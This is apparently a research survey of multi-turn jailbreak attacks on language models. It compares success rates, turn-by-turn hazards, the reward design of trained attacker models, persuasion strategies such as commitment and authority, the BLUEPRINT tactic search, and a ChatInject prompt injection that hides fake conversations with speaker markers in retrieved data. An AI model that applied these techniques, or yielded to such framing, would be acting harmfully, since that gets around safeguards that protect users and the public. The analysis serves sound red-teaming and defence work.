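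Conley and Chang's single prompts were also adversarial but succeeded against GPT-5.2 only 4.74% of the time. The two companies' single-turn results for the same model differ by a factor of 13. The tests surely differed in subjects and judges as well as in technique, but weak single prompts could account for much of a large gap.

*MultiBreak* (2026), a large collection of multi-turn attacks, uses a stronger baseline. It compares its conversations with single prompts from ADV-LLM, a model built to write jailbreaks, using one prompt for each harmful goal. The conversations still succeeded more often, and the gap was larger for longer conversations. Both formats used the same goals, which removes the main problem with Cisco's comparison. But the single prompts and the conversations came from different sources, so the difference may partly reflect the quality of each source.

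### Developers' own tests

AI companies publish some multi-turn results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests at its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well in conversations as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the model's behaviour in both formats.

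According to Anthropic's model cards, Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 performed comparably to Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had updated its multi-turn tests for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new forms of attack. Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation. That could matter for turn counts, because a model that questions the attacker at the second turn may reveal less before it refuses.

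Changes in a company's tests can make its results hard to compare over time. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives multi-turn results in ten risk categories. For suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 94% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the summary attributes the improvement to updated graders, so some of it may come from the change in scoring. These tests also cover how a model treats a user in distress, which is separate from whether it resists manipulation.

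OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 includes a test that inserted known jailbreaks into requests from the company's other safety tests. Because the attacks were prepared in advance, the test cannot measure what an attacker gains by adapting to the model's replies. OpenAI also removed the examples that all its models, including older ones, had consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but results on the remaining examples don't show how often the jailbreaks would work on the full set.

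The newest models in Cisco's figures are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are all older than the current Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Anthropic's September 2026 results cover Mythos 5.1, one version before the current one, but they come from the company's own tests and cannot be compared with Cisco's percentages.

### How well does one score predict the other?

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, with 1 meaning the orders are identical and 0 meaning they are unrelated. For the 13 models in Cisco's table, the correlation between single-prompt and multi-turn rates is between 0.5 and 0.63, allowing for the close single-prompt rates of the Claude models. Much of the disagreement comes from Nova 2 Lite, without which the correlation would be between 0.71 and 0.87. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, the correlation is 0.64 for illegal activities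 and 0.86 for offensive content, though with only seven models either figure could easily be wrong by a wide margin.

Single-prompt scores partly predict multi-turn scores. In Cisco's table, the seven models with single-prompt attack success rates below 5% all had multi-turn rates below 25%. The six with higher single-prompt rates had multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%, so a poor single-prompt score did little to predict a model's multi-turn score.

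Single-prompt results are least useful for choosing between models that all do well on them. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied with fewer than 2% of the requests about illegal activities when these were sent alone, but when the conversation was included, GPT-4o Mini complied with 33.5% and Gemini with 0.2%. A low single-prompt rate also doesn't set an upper limit on the rate in conversation. Human testers raised the attack success rate against CYGNET from 0% to 70.4%. Developers therefore need multi-turn tests to find out how a model will behave in conversation.

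## At which turn do models give way?

Studies report that models give way anywhere from the first turn to some point after the fourth. In some, extra turns keep helping the attacker up to about the seventh or eighth. In others, most jailbreaks happen straight away and later messages add almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from how the attackers open. An attacker that starts with its best argument often succeeds on its first message, which is impossible for one that starts with small talk.

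### Success rates that rise with the turn limit

In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker for conversations of up to five turns using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards. They then varied the turn limit. The success rate rose with the limit and levelled off after about four turns against Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and more gradually against Llama 3.1 8B. Extra turns beyond the five used in training still helped, but the gains ended at around seven or eight. Attacks that involve no training levelled off later, so the point where extra turns stop helping depends on the attacker as well as the target.

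If an attacker stops at its first success, a higher turn limit can only add successes, so a rising curve doesn't show that a model weakens as the conversation goes on. To show that, the hazard, which is the chance that a message works on a goal still unbroken, would have to rise. For example, a message at turn five would have to be more likely to work on the remaining goals than a message at turn one was on all of them.

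*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) suggests that long exchanges weaken a model's defences. Its attacker, Grok 3 Mini, disguises a harmful request and sends it to the target. If the target refuses, the attacker reads the reply and tries a new version in the same conversation. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded on 35% of requests in one turn and 86% within five.

These two figures give no sign that models weaken as the conversation goes on. The share of unbroken requests fell from 65% after the first turn to 14% after the fifth, so on average about 32% of the remaining requests broke on each later turn, slightly less than the 35% that broke on the first. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would have broken 88% of requests, close to the actual 86%. The requests that survive the first turn are presumably harder, so a steady success rate could hide some weakening,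 but it could equally come from the attacker learning from each refusal. The attacker also keeps a database of approaches that worked on earlier requests, so some of its skill comes from other conversations.

### Conversations written in advance

*MultiBreak* seems to offer better evidence that length matters, because its conversations beat single prompts by a wider margin the longer they were. The collection holds 10,389 conversations of two to six turns. The researchers looked closely at the five subject categories where single prompts had done worst and found increases of up to 44.8% with six-turn conversations. Choosing the worst categories exaggerates the gain, because some will have scored low by chance and would have scored higher on a second test anyway.

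The program that wrote the conversations picked each one's length at random beforehand. A goal reached in six turns may therefore have needed only two. The researchers kept only conversations that had worked against enough of their test models, which raises the success rate.

In *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), models' safety scores fell markedly after the fourth turn under one type of attack, which argues from false premises. The scores had moved up and down over the first three turns. The fall was largest for ethics and aggression. The benchmark contains 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns in English and Chinese, and a judge model scores the safety of each reply from 1 to 10.

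The turn at which models give way probably reflects how people wrote the conversations. Annotators played the user and steered each conversation towards something harmful, while GPT-4 or one of two Chinese models replied. The models under test later received these finished conversations, including the other models' replies, as their history. If the annotators usually took three or four turns to reach the harmful part, any vulnerable model's scores would drop at that point.

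Annotators could stop once a jailbreak had clearly worked or failed, so the scores at turn eight come from fewer conversations than those at turn three, and those conversations may have a different mix of goals. A fairer comparison of turns would put the same harmful request at turn two in some conversations and at turn six in others.

### Success on the first message

The attacker in *PsychJail* could take up to five turns, but its first message succeeded on 63% to 71% of the 543 test prompts, depending on the target. The median successful turn was 1 for all four targets, which were small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of them were the same Mistral and Qwen models against which TROJail's attacker needed about four turns to reach its highest success rate.

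In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found something similar with much stronger targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). An attacker model pursued five goals against each target in 15 conversations of up to ten turns. Four ended in a jailbreak, three at the first turn and one at the second. In the three first-turn jailbreaks, the attacker gave an academic or professional reason for the request, and the target complied fully. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first but complied when the attacker presented the same task as a security training exercise.

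The other 11 conversations ran for all ten turns without a jailbreak, so none of the more than 80 messages the attacker sent from the third turn on succeeded. But four jailbreaks are too few to establish a pattern. The 95% interval for the share of jailbreaks that come at the first turn runs from about 19% to 99%, and Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating any of the results as a stable property of the models.

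In the failed conversations, the targets' replies varied at first, then settled into refusal by turns six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models detected a persistent attack and became more resistant to it. The attacker may also have got worse as the conversations went on. It had learned only from single-message attacks, and in trial runs of 30 turns it drifted from its goal after about 15 and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. The attacker still refused to write a message three times, each time in a conversation with Gemini.

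Another possible cause is that each target's context included its own earlier refusals, and a model that tends to continue patterns will tend to keep refusing. That would help explain why long conversations became safer here but less safe in SafeDialBench, where the context instead contained replies that other models had given to annotators.

### Attackers that hurry and attackers that wait

Suppose the museum chatbot will give its password to anyone who offers a good enough excuse. One visitor starts with the excuse and gets the password at turn one. Another asks three questions about the river gallery first, then gives the same excuse and gets the password at turn four. The chatbot is equally weak in both conversations. The second took three more turns only because the visitor's first three messages didn't ask for the password.

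PsychJail and TROJail come close to this comparison. Both started from the small model Qwen2.5 3B and trained it on the same 520 harmful requests with a limit of five turns. They attacked the same four targets and used the same judge. PsychJail succeeded 87.3% of the time and TROJail, which had three attempts at each goal, 86.2%. One important difference between them was the reward.

PsychJail's reward for success is

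reward = the largest value of s_t ÷ t over the conversation

where s_t is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the reply at turn t is harmful. A perfect score at the first turn earns 1, at the second 0.5 and at the fifth 0.2. A reply that scores only 0.6 at the first turn therefore earns more than a perfect one at the second. The researchers justify the discount by pointing out that real users have limited patience.

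In TROJail, Xiong and colleagues reward the attacker for the harmfulness of the final reply and give no bonus for finishing early. They add two smaller rewards for the messages along the way. One is zero if the message triggers a refusal, and otherwise equals the harmfulness of the reply. The other measures how close the reply is in meaning to the harmful goal, multiplied by the turn number and divided by the total number of turns. In a five-turn conversation, closeness at the first turn counts a fifth as much as at the last. TROJail therefore rewards its attacker for approaching the goal gradually, whereas PsychJail rewards early success.

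PsychJail's training records show the effect of such incentives. During training, the average turn of the first success fell by roughly one to three turns, depending on the target. The targets did not change, so the whole fall came from changes in the attacker. Some of it would have happened under any reward, since a better attacker needs fewer attempts. But when the researchers removed the division by t, successes came later, and the average success rate against Qwen2.5 7B also dropped from 93.0% to 90.4%.

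In *PsychJail*, the attacker learned to write first messages that were persuasive enough to work by themselves on most prompts. The researchers had not expected the discount to produce a single-message attack. They reasoned that a safety-trained model would refuse a blunt first request, forcing the attacker to build up to it over several turns. The second and third turns still added 12.5 percentage points to the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B and 30.4 against Mistral 7B.

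An attacker also has a reason to wait before sending very harmful messages. Xiong and colleagues inserted extra messages at the beginning or middle of existing attack conversations and graded them in six levels of harmfulness, with outright refusal by the target as the highest. Moderately harmful insertions made the final reply more harmful than in the original conversation, while very harmful ones made it far less harmful. Asking for too much early can therefore weaken the rest of the attack, at least if the refusal stays in the conversation history. Crescendo partly avoids this problem by deleting refused exchanges.

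Xiong and colleagues also found that, in successful attacks, the replies moved steadily closer in meaning to the goal, while their harmfulness jumped only at the last turn. The jump is partly a result of the stopping rule, because the attack ends as soon as a reply passes the harmfulness threshold, so no earlier reply can have passed it. The steady change in meaning is more informative because the stopping rule does not require it.

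Other attacks designed to start gently also succeed later than PsychJail. X-Teaming, which plans its conversations in phases, averaged three to five turns in its successful conversations. The average turn at which an attack succeeds is therefore weak evidence about a target unless it can be compared with the same attacker's average against another target.

### Do harder goals and harder targets take more turns?

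Harder goals seem to take the same attacker more turns. Xiong and colleagues graded prompts from two test sets by how many of eight other attacks had failed on them. The more of those attacks had failed on a prompt, the more turns TROJail took on average when it succeeded. This result is not circular, because the grades came from other attacks, four of them single-turn. The average leaves out TROJail's failures, which probably makes the trend look weaker than it is.

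An attacker that stops at its first success will automatically take more turns on any prompt where its early messages fail. Xiong and colleagues describe this as the attacker devoting more turns to difficult prompts, but the attacker doesn't need to decide to do so.

Comparing targets is harder. TROJail's success rate rose most gradually against Llama 3.1 8B, which was also more resistant overall than Mistral or Qwen. In PsychJail, which tested the same three models and Gemma 2 9B, successful attacks came earlier on average against the more resistant models. The hazards in the table below are calculated from the published success rates.

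| Target | Jailbroken by turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | Hazard at turn 2 | Hazard at turn 3 | Mean successful turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 34% | 7% | 1.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.2% | 44% | 6% | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 67% | 23% | 1.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 76% | 28% | 1.37 |

Attacks on Mistral have the highest success rate by the third turn, but the successful ones also took the most turns on average. When the first message failed against Mistral, the second usually worked, and these later successes raised the average. When the first message failed against Llama, later messages usually failed too, and the average excludes failed attacks. Llama has the lowest average of the four models even though it resisted the most prompts, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean a model is weak.

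The targets barely differ at the first turn either, with Mistral slightly ahead of the others. They differ most clearly at the second turn, where Mistral's hazard is more than twice Llama's. For this attack, a model's response after its first refusal is a better indicator of its resistance than its response to the opening message.

The comparison is weakened by the researchers' use of a separate attacker trained against each target. The attacker trained on Mistral may have learned to rely on a second message because that worked so often. A cleaner test would use one attacker against all four targets. The researchers did this for success rates and found large differences. The attacker trained on Mistral succeeded on only 48% of HarmBench prompts against Llama, compared with 83.5% for the attacker trained on Llama. They did not publish a turn-by-turn breakdown of these tests, so we don't know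 whether the hazards would keep the same order.

### What the length of a conversation gives away

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) provides the largest set of turn counts, from 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models. Each attack could last up to eight turns, and the attacker could delete up to two exchanges, which did not count towards the eight. About 70% of the attacks succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and the rest all ran to the eight-turn limit.

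The published totals also give a rough estimate of the hazard, the chance that an attack succeeds at a given turn if it hasn't already. Of the 2,926 conversations that reached a sixth turn, 21.9% succeeded by the eighth, making up only about one in eight of all successes. The hazard averaged about 17% per turn over the first five turns and 8% over the last three. So even an attack that starts with harmless questions is most likely to succeed early, presumably because the easier goals have already been achieved by the sixth turn.

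Ozmen and Majumdar collected these conversations to build a detector. They represented each message's wording or meaning as a list of numbers, so each conversation became a path through a mathematical space. They measured each path's length, speed and shape, and trained a classifier to tell successful attacks from failed ones.

The classifier's near-perfect initial result relied most on the number of turns. Its AUROC was 0.991, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Failed attacks always continued to turn eight, so a conversation that ended at turn three had almost certainly succeeded. Removing the turn count made no difference, because the length of the path also grows with every message and gave the classifier the same information.

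To remove this clue, the researchers kept only conversations that reached six turns and truncated each to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate that conversation length accounted for 95.1% of the original detector's power to separate the two groups, measured on a squared scale. The exact figure deserves little weight because they assumed that length follows a bell curve within each group, although every failure had the same length, and compared the full set of attacks with a smaller set that excluded the quick successes. Even without that figure, the fall in AUROC is large enough to show that the original detector relied heavily on length.

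Average turn counts that include failures also depend on the turn limit. The average over all the Crescendo attacks is about 4.7 turns, and more than half of that comes from failures, each counted as eight turns because Ozmen and Majumdar set the limit at eight. With a limit of 20, the average would be much higher for the same models.

A deployed detector can't use a conversation's final length, because it has to judge the conversation before it ends. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.61 when it used only the first two turns of the conversations that reached six turns, so the opening of a long attack weakly predicts how it will end.

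## Which persuasion strategies work on which models?

Persuasion makes nearly every tested model more likely to comply, but findings differ on which kinds work best. The strategy that appears most effective against a given model can also change with the wording or the test set. Models differ most clearly when the attacks being compared have little in common, such as a friendly conversation and a request disguised as code.

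Suppose the museum chatbot resists two stories but gives its password to a visitor with a third, for a strategy count of three. If the museum also records that the successful visitor posed as a technician, it knows what to fix, and the next tester knows what to try first. Recording the failed stories too would show whether they were different approaches or the same one twice.

### Lists of persuasion techniques

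Most of the strategy types come from social psychology. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described six principles of influence and later added a seventh, unity, the pull of a shared identity. Researchers were already trying the original six on chatbots in 2023.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) grouped 40 persuasion techniques into 13 strategies, including honest ones, such as logical appeal and expert endorsement, and dishonest ones, such as threats and false promises. They trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite a blunt harmful request using a named technique, then tried all 40 techniques on 42 requests, three from each of 14 risk categories. In a second experiment, they retrained the rewriting model on prompts that had worked and applied different techniques in turn. Within ten trials, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B,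 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure combines many techniques and repeated attempts, so it can't show which techniques mattered.

Later studies using the same list broadly agree on the strongest techniques. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) names logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation and evidence-based persuasion. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested open models in several Indian languages, found the first three much more effective than appeals to confirmation bias. Attacks succeeded more often in English and Hindi than in some other languages, often because the models were less fluent in the others rather than safer.

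Zeng and colleagues' method puts the whole appeal into one message. Their list of persuasion strategies includes foot-in-the-door, which relies on a series of growing requests, but one message can only imitate such a series.

### Cialdini's principles with matched controls

In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested the seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. They asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a legal drug (Fortune, 2025). The model complied with 33.3% of ordinary prompts and 72.0% of persuasive ones.

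The same group then ran a larger experiment, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked the models for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

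| Principle | What the persuasive prompt uses | Control | With persuasion | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Agreement to an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other people doing the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
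| Reciprocity | A favour to return | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the persuasion, including an attempt at flattery. The 16-point rise applies to requests that models sometimes grant, because the researchers excluded substances that the models always or never helped with.

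Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each one. The controls support this warning. They used no deliberate persuasion, yet compliance with them ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than any principle produced.

Commitment also had an advantage over the other principles because it used an earlier turn. In the published example, the model answers an easier chemistry question before receiving the real request, while the control has only the real request. The 36-point rise therefore combines any pressure to be consistent with the effect of having a related answer in the history. A control that began with an unrelated chemistry question would help separate the two effects.

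### Rankings for six open models

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) compared how six open models respond to seven persuasion principles. An uncensored model rewrote 520 harmful requests once for each principle, and the researchers sent every version to all six models as a single message. They ranked the principles by the average amount of harmful information in the replies.

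Scarcity was the most effective strategy against Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 but ranked sixth against Phi-4. Authority was the most effective against Phi-4 and Gemma 3 but the least effective against Llama 3. Unity worked best on DeepSeek-R1. The researchers call these rankings "persuasive fingerprints."

Commitment ranked fifth or sixth for every model, though it had by far the largest effect in Meincke and colleagues' experiment. The difference in format could explain this, because a single message can only claim that the model agreed to something earlier, while in a conversation the model can actually agree first. If so, the strength of a type of strategy depends on the number of turns.

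The rankings don't show how far apart the principles are. Replies from Llama 2 to the persuasive prompts averaged only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gaps between its seven principles are probably small, and some might change places in a second run. The success rates are also hard to compare. Phi-4's rose from 0.8% to 29.4%, but the lower figure comes from one attempt per request, while the higher one counts a request as a success if any of seven attempts worked.

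### BLUEPRINT's search for combinations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, used a search program to combine tactics. Their attack, BLUEPRINT, has 18 factors in five families:

- Task framing makes the request clear, limited and easy to carry out.
- Legitimacy includes authority, precedent and official reasons.
- Relational factors include warmth, shared purpose and returned favours.
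- Pressure includes urgency, possible losses and consistency with earlier steps.
- Reward has a single factor, an immediate benefit.

A plan switches each factor on or off in each of four turns, which makes 72 switches and 2⁷² possible plans. The program tries a plan in a conversation and uses the judge's final score, from 1 to 5, as its reward. Similar plans form branches of a tree, and the program chooses the next branch to explore by the highest value of

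Q ÷ N + c × √(ln N_parent ÷ N)

where Q is the branch's total reward, N is the number of times the program has tried it, and N_parent is the same number for the branch it grew from. Q ÷ N favours branches that have scored well, while the square root favours neglected ones. The constant c sets the balance. The search ends at the first score of 5 or after 24 plans. Another component invents a persona and setting and keeps them consistent from turn to turn.

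On 80 HarmBench behaviours, BLUEPRINT succeeded every time against Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 98.8% of the time against DeepSeek V3.2. These models failed too often to have a visible pattern of weakness. For the other three, Chen and colleagues calculated

Δ = P(success | family used at turn k) − P(success | family not used at turn k)

The table gives the results for the first two turns, in percentage points.

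| Target | ASR | Family with the largest Δ | Δ for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 75.0% | Pressure, +15.5 | +13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | Relational, +18.3 | −15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.5% | Legitimacy, +23.3 | −41.3 |

Most of these figures could be due to chance, even though they differ considerably between the three models. Even if a family appeared in half of the 80 conversations, the margin of error on Δ would be about 22 points. Chen and colleagues also caution against reading the figures as causal. Successful attacks already scored 0.64 to 1.58 points higher than failed ones at the first turn, whichever family they opened with, so Δ partly reflects which behaviours were easy to elicit.

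An experiment on GLM-4.7 shows that the associations can be misleading. Legitimacy at the third turn had a Δ of +37.2, the largest positive figure reported for any model, but when the researchers removed legitimacy from the attack, the success rate rose slightly, from 75.0% to 77.5%. Removing task framing cut it to 56.2% and removing reward to 57.5%, while removing relational factors or pressure cut it to 71.2%. The full attack succeeded 70.0% of the time in a separate test, compared with 75.0% here, so the smaller changes mean little. The search can also replace a missing family with another, so the experiment measures how hard each family is to replace. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on GPT-5.1 or GPT-OSS-120B.

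After a refusal or a very cautious reply, switching to task framing was the only change of strategy family that raised the average score on all three resistant models, though this finding rests on just 43 switches. Task framing makes a request concrete, which is hardly persuasion in Cialdini's sense.

In *PsychJail*, narrative appeals accounted for nearly all jailbreaks of Gemma 2 9B, while a much wider range of strategies worked on Mistral 7B. The paper presents these vulnerability profiles as a conjecture. Each target had its own trained attacker, so the attackers' habits could explain some of the differences.

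### Persuasion hidden in an agent's data

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared persuasion techniques in a prompt injection attack on agents. The attacker hides an invented conversation in data that the agent retrieves with a tool, such as a web page. In it, a user gradually persuades an assistant to carry out the attacker's instruction. Time pressure and threats of social punishment generally worked best, and negotiation worked worst.

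The length of the invented conversation barely affected the success rate, though longer conversations made the agent worse at its real user's task. The agent reads the whole conversation as one long message and never replies between turns, so the result doesn't show that extra turns are useless to an attacker who can read and answer the target's replies.

Message format made a bigger difference than adding turns. Across six open models and two sets of tasks, attacks using invented conversations in plain text succeeded 13.8% of the time on average. The rate rose to 45.6% when the attacker added the markers a model normally uses to tell who is speaking. A developer who saw only the second figure might blame persuasion for a weakness that lies largely in how the model separates trusted instructions from retrieved data.

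### Training against one conversation pattern

*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (Nihal, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sorts conversations by their overall shape into five patterns: technical lessons, personal stories, hypothetical scenarios, requests for information and practical problems. Each pattern has stages, such as a general question followed by a specific one, and a conversation could last four turns. The study tested 12 models on 300 harmful goals.

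The researchers' largest test gives little support for their conclusion that models have distinct weaknesses. The success rate of attacks on Claude 3 Haiku varied far more by subject than by pattern. It ranged from 18.7% for physical harm to 49.3% for harassment, but only from 32.7% to 36.7% across the five patterns.

The differences between patterns were larger on a separate set of 50 especially toxic goals, but the rankings can differ between the two sets. On the 50 goals, personal stories worked best against Gemini 2.0 Flash (58%), while technical lessons were among the least successful patterns (42%). On the 300 goals, technical lessons worked best (71.3%) and personal stories worst (66.7%). The patterns may suit different subjects, but with only 50 goals, the result on the smaller set could easily be chance.

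At least one of the five patterns succeeded on 75% of the goals against Claude 3 Haiku, twice the rate of the best single pattern. Nihal and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the patterns exploit different weaknesses. But five independent attempts at the same success rates would have succeeded at least once on about 89% of the goals by chance alone. Testing the claim requires comparing the five patterns with five runs of the best one.

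Their training experiment is more informative. They trained Vicuna 13B on 150 attacks that used requests for information, each paired with a refusal, and on 150 harmless conversations with the same structure. The table averages the published success rates over ten subjects.

| Pattern used by the attacker | Before training | After training | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information (trained against) | 86% | 31% | 55 |
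| Technical lessons | 83% | 45% | 38 |
| Personal stories | 80% | 44% | 36 |
| Practical problems | 86% | 50% | 36 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | 86% | 53% | 33 |

Defence against one pattern seems to generalise partly to the others, although the researchers write that it does not. In these figures, the success rates of the untrained patterns fell by about two thirds as much as that of the trained one, and by about half as much on Mistral 7B. Some of the shared improvement could be because the models became more likely to refuse any request. The researchers checked that the trained models could still predict harmless text well, but this does not test whether they would answer harmless questions.

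An attacker who can switch strategies still succeeds often. A developer who retested Vicuna only with requests for information would report a 31% success rate, but an attacker who switched to hypothetical scenarios would succeed 53% of the time.

The number of families the trained model resists depends on the threshold. It resists one of the five if resisting means an attack success rate below 40%, three if it means below 50%, and all five if it means below 55%. Training against one family also strengthened the model against the rest, so the five are not independent defences. The individual rates are therefore more useful than a count of families resisted.

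### A profile of success rates

A strategy profile lists the attack success rate for each family, with the same behaviours and the same budget:

profile = (ASR₁, ASR₂, …, ASR_F)

Suppose testers try five families of persuasion strategies on 100 behaviours each. Against model A, role-play succeeds on 60 behaviours and each of the other families on 5. Against model B, every family succeeds on 16. Both models have an average success rate of 16% across the families.

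An attacker who picks a family of persuasion strategies at random does equally well against models A and B. An attacker who knows how well each family works on each model can use role-play against model A and succeed 60% of the time, but no single family succeeds more than 16% of the time against model B. Defending against role-play is therefore the obvious first step for model A's developers, while no one family stands out as a priority for model B's.

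Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, the area under the discovery curve, can hide this difference. Suppose the other families break only behaviours that role-play also breaks on model A, and all five break the same 16 on model B. If the attacker tries role-play last, model A scores 0.05 × 4 + 0.60 = 0.8, the same as model B's 0.16 × 5, but if role-play comes first, model A scores 0.60 × 5 = 3.0.

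A profile doesn't show how much the families overlap in the behaviours they break. If each of the five families breaks 16 behaviours on model B, an attacker who tries them all could break anywhere from 16, if the behaviours are all the same, to 80, if none are shared. A report should also give the union coverage, which is the number of behaviours that at least one family breaks.

The highest rate in a profile also tends to be an overestimate. If all five families truly have a 16% chance of success on each of 100 behaviours, the highest measured rate will average about 20%, because chance pushes some measured rates above 16%. Testers should therefore confirm an apparent weak spot on new behaviours.

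Profiles are most useful when the families differ greatly. Cisco's five conversational families differed by only about ten points on average. Chen and colleagues found much larger differences when they also tested attacks that don't use persuasion. For example, FlipAttack disguises a request by reversing text, and CodeAttack presents it as unfinished code.

| Target | FlipAttack | CodeAttack | BLUEPRINT |
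|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 21.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 37.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5% | 5.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.0% | 52.5% | 42.5% |

Gemini was far more vulnerable than GPT-OSS-120B to reversed text but much less vulnerable to disguised code. Differences this large across 80 behaviours are very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B resisted BLUEPRINT better than any other model, so a profile limited to persuasion would not have shown its greatest weakness in this table.

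### When the labels overlap

Profiles from different studies are hard to compare because the same label can cover different tactics. Nihal and colleagues used "authority" for aggressive commands, such as those from an attacker pretending to be the model's developer, and dropped it from their patterns after it succeeded less than 2% of the time in early tests. Meincke and colleagues used the term for a request from a famous scientist, which raised compliance by ten points. Nihal and colleagues also dropped urgency, which succeeded about 3% of the time, though time pressure was one of the strongest techniques in *ChatInject*.

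Researchers also group strategies into families differently. Zeng and colleagues treat commitment as a strategy of its own, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups it with emotional appeals and reciprocity, and Chen and colleagues group it with urgency. The same successful attacks could therefore produce three different profiles of which strategies work on a model.

An attack labelled as leaving out a tactic can still contain it. Chen and colleagues told BLUEPRINT to leave out any description of how the target should regard the exchange, for example as routine professional help. A judge model still found such a description in 70% to 85% of the generated scenarios, depending on the turn.

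People may also disagree about which strategy a message uses. When the museum visitor says she is leading a school party, one annotator might call it role-play and another an appeal to authority. Two reviewers sorted 45 published attacks for *SoK*, a survey by Li and colleagues, and at first disagreed on five, even though they could give each attack several labels. Chen and colleagues had five people check the harm scores but not the strategy labels, which came from the model that wrote the messages.

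Researchers can measure agreement on labels with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of messages on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. If they agree on 70% of messages and chance would produce 40%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

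Labelling mistakes make success rates look more similar across strategy families than they are. If annotators put a fifth of the attacks on model A in the wrong family, spread evenly over the others, role-play's measured success rate falls from 60% to 49%, while the rate for each of the other families rises from 5% to about 8%.

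## Does the conversation matter, or only the extra tries?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may grant it the next time. An attacker with ten turns has ten chances, and multi-turn attacks may succeed only because of these extra chances, with trust, escalation and persuasion adding nothing. *Reject, Remember, Retry* attributes this objection to a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, and accepts that nobody can claim a conversation helps an attacker without comparing attacks that use the same number of queries.

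### The arithmetic of repeated tries

In the simplest version of the objection, every try has the same chance of success, h, whatever came before it. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − h)ⁿ, so

success within n tries = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Suppose the museum chatbot has a 20% chance of giving out its password each time a visitor asks, regardless of earlier requests. A visitor who asks up to five times has a 67% chance of getting it, and one who asks up to ten times has an 89% chance. The chatbot is no weaker at the tenth request than at the first. The average number of requests needed is one divided by the success rate, or five, so it adds no information to the 20% figure.

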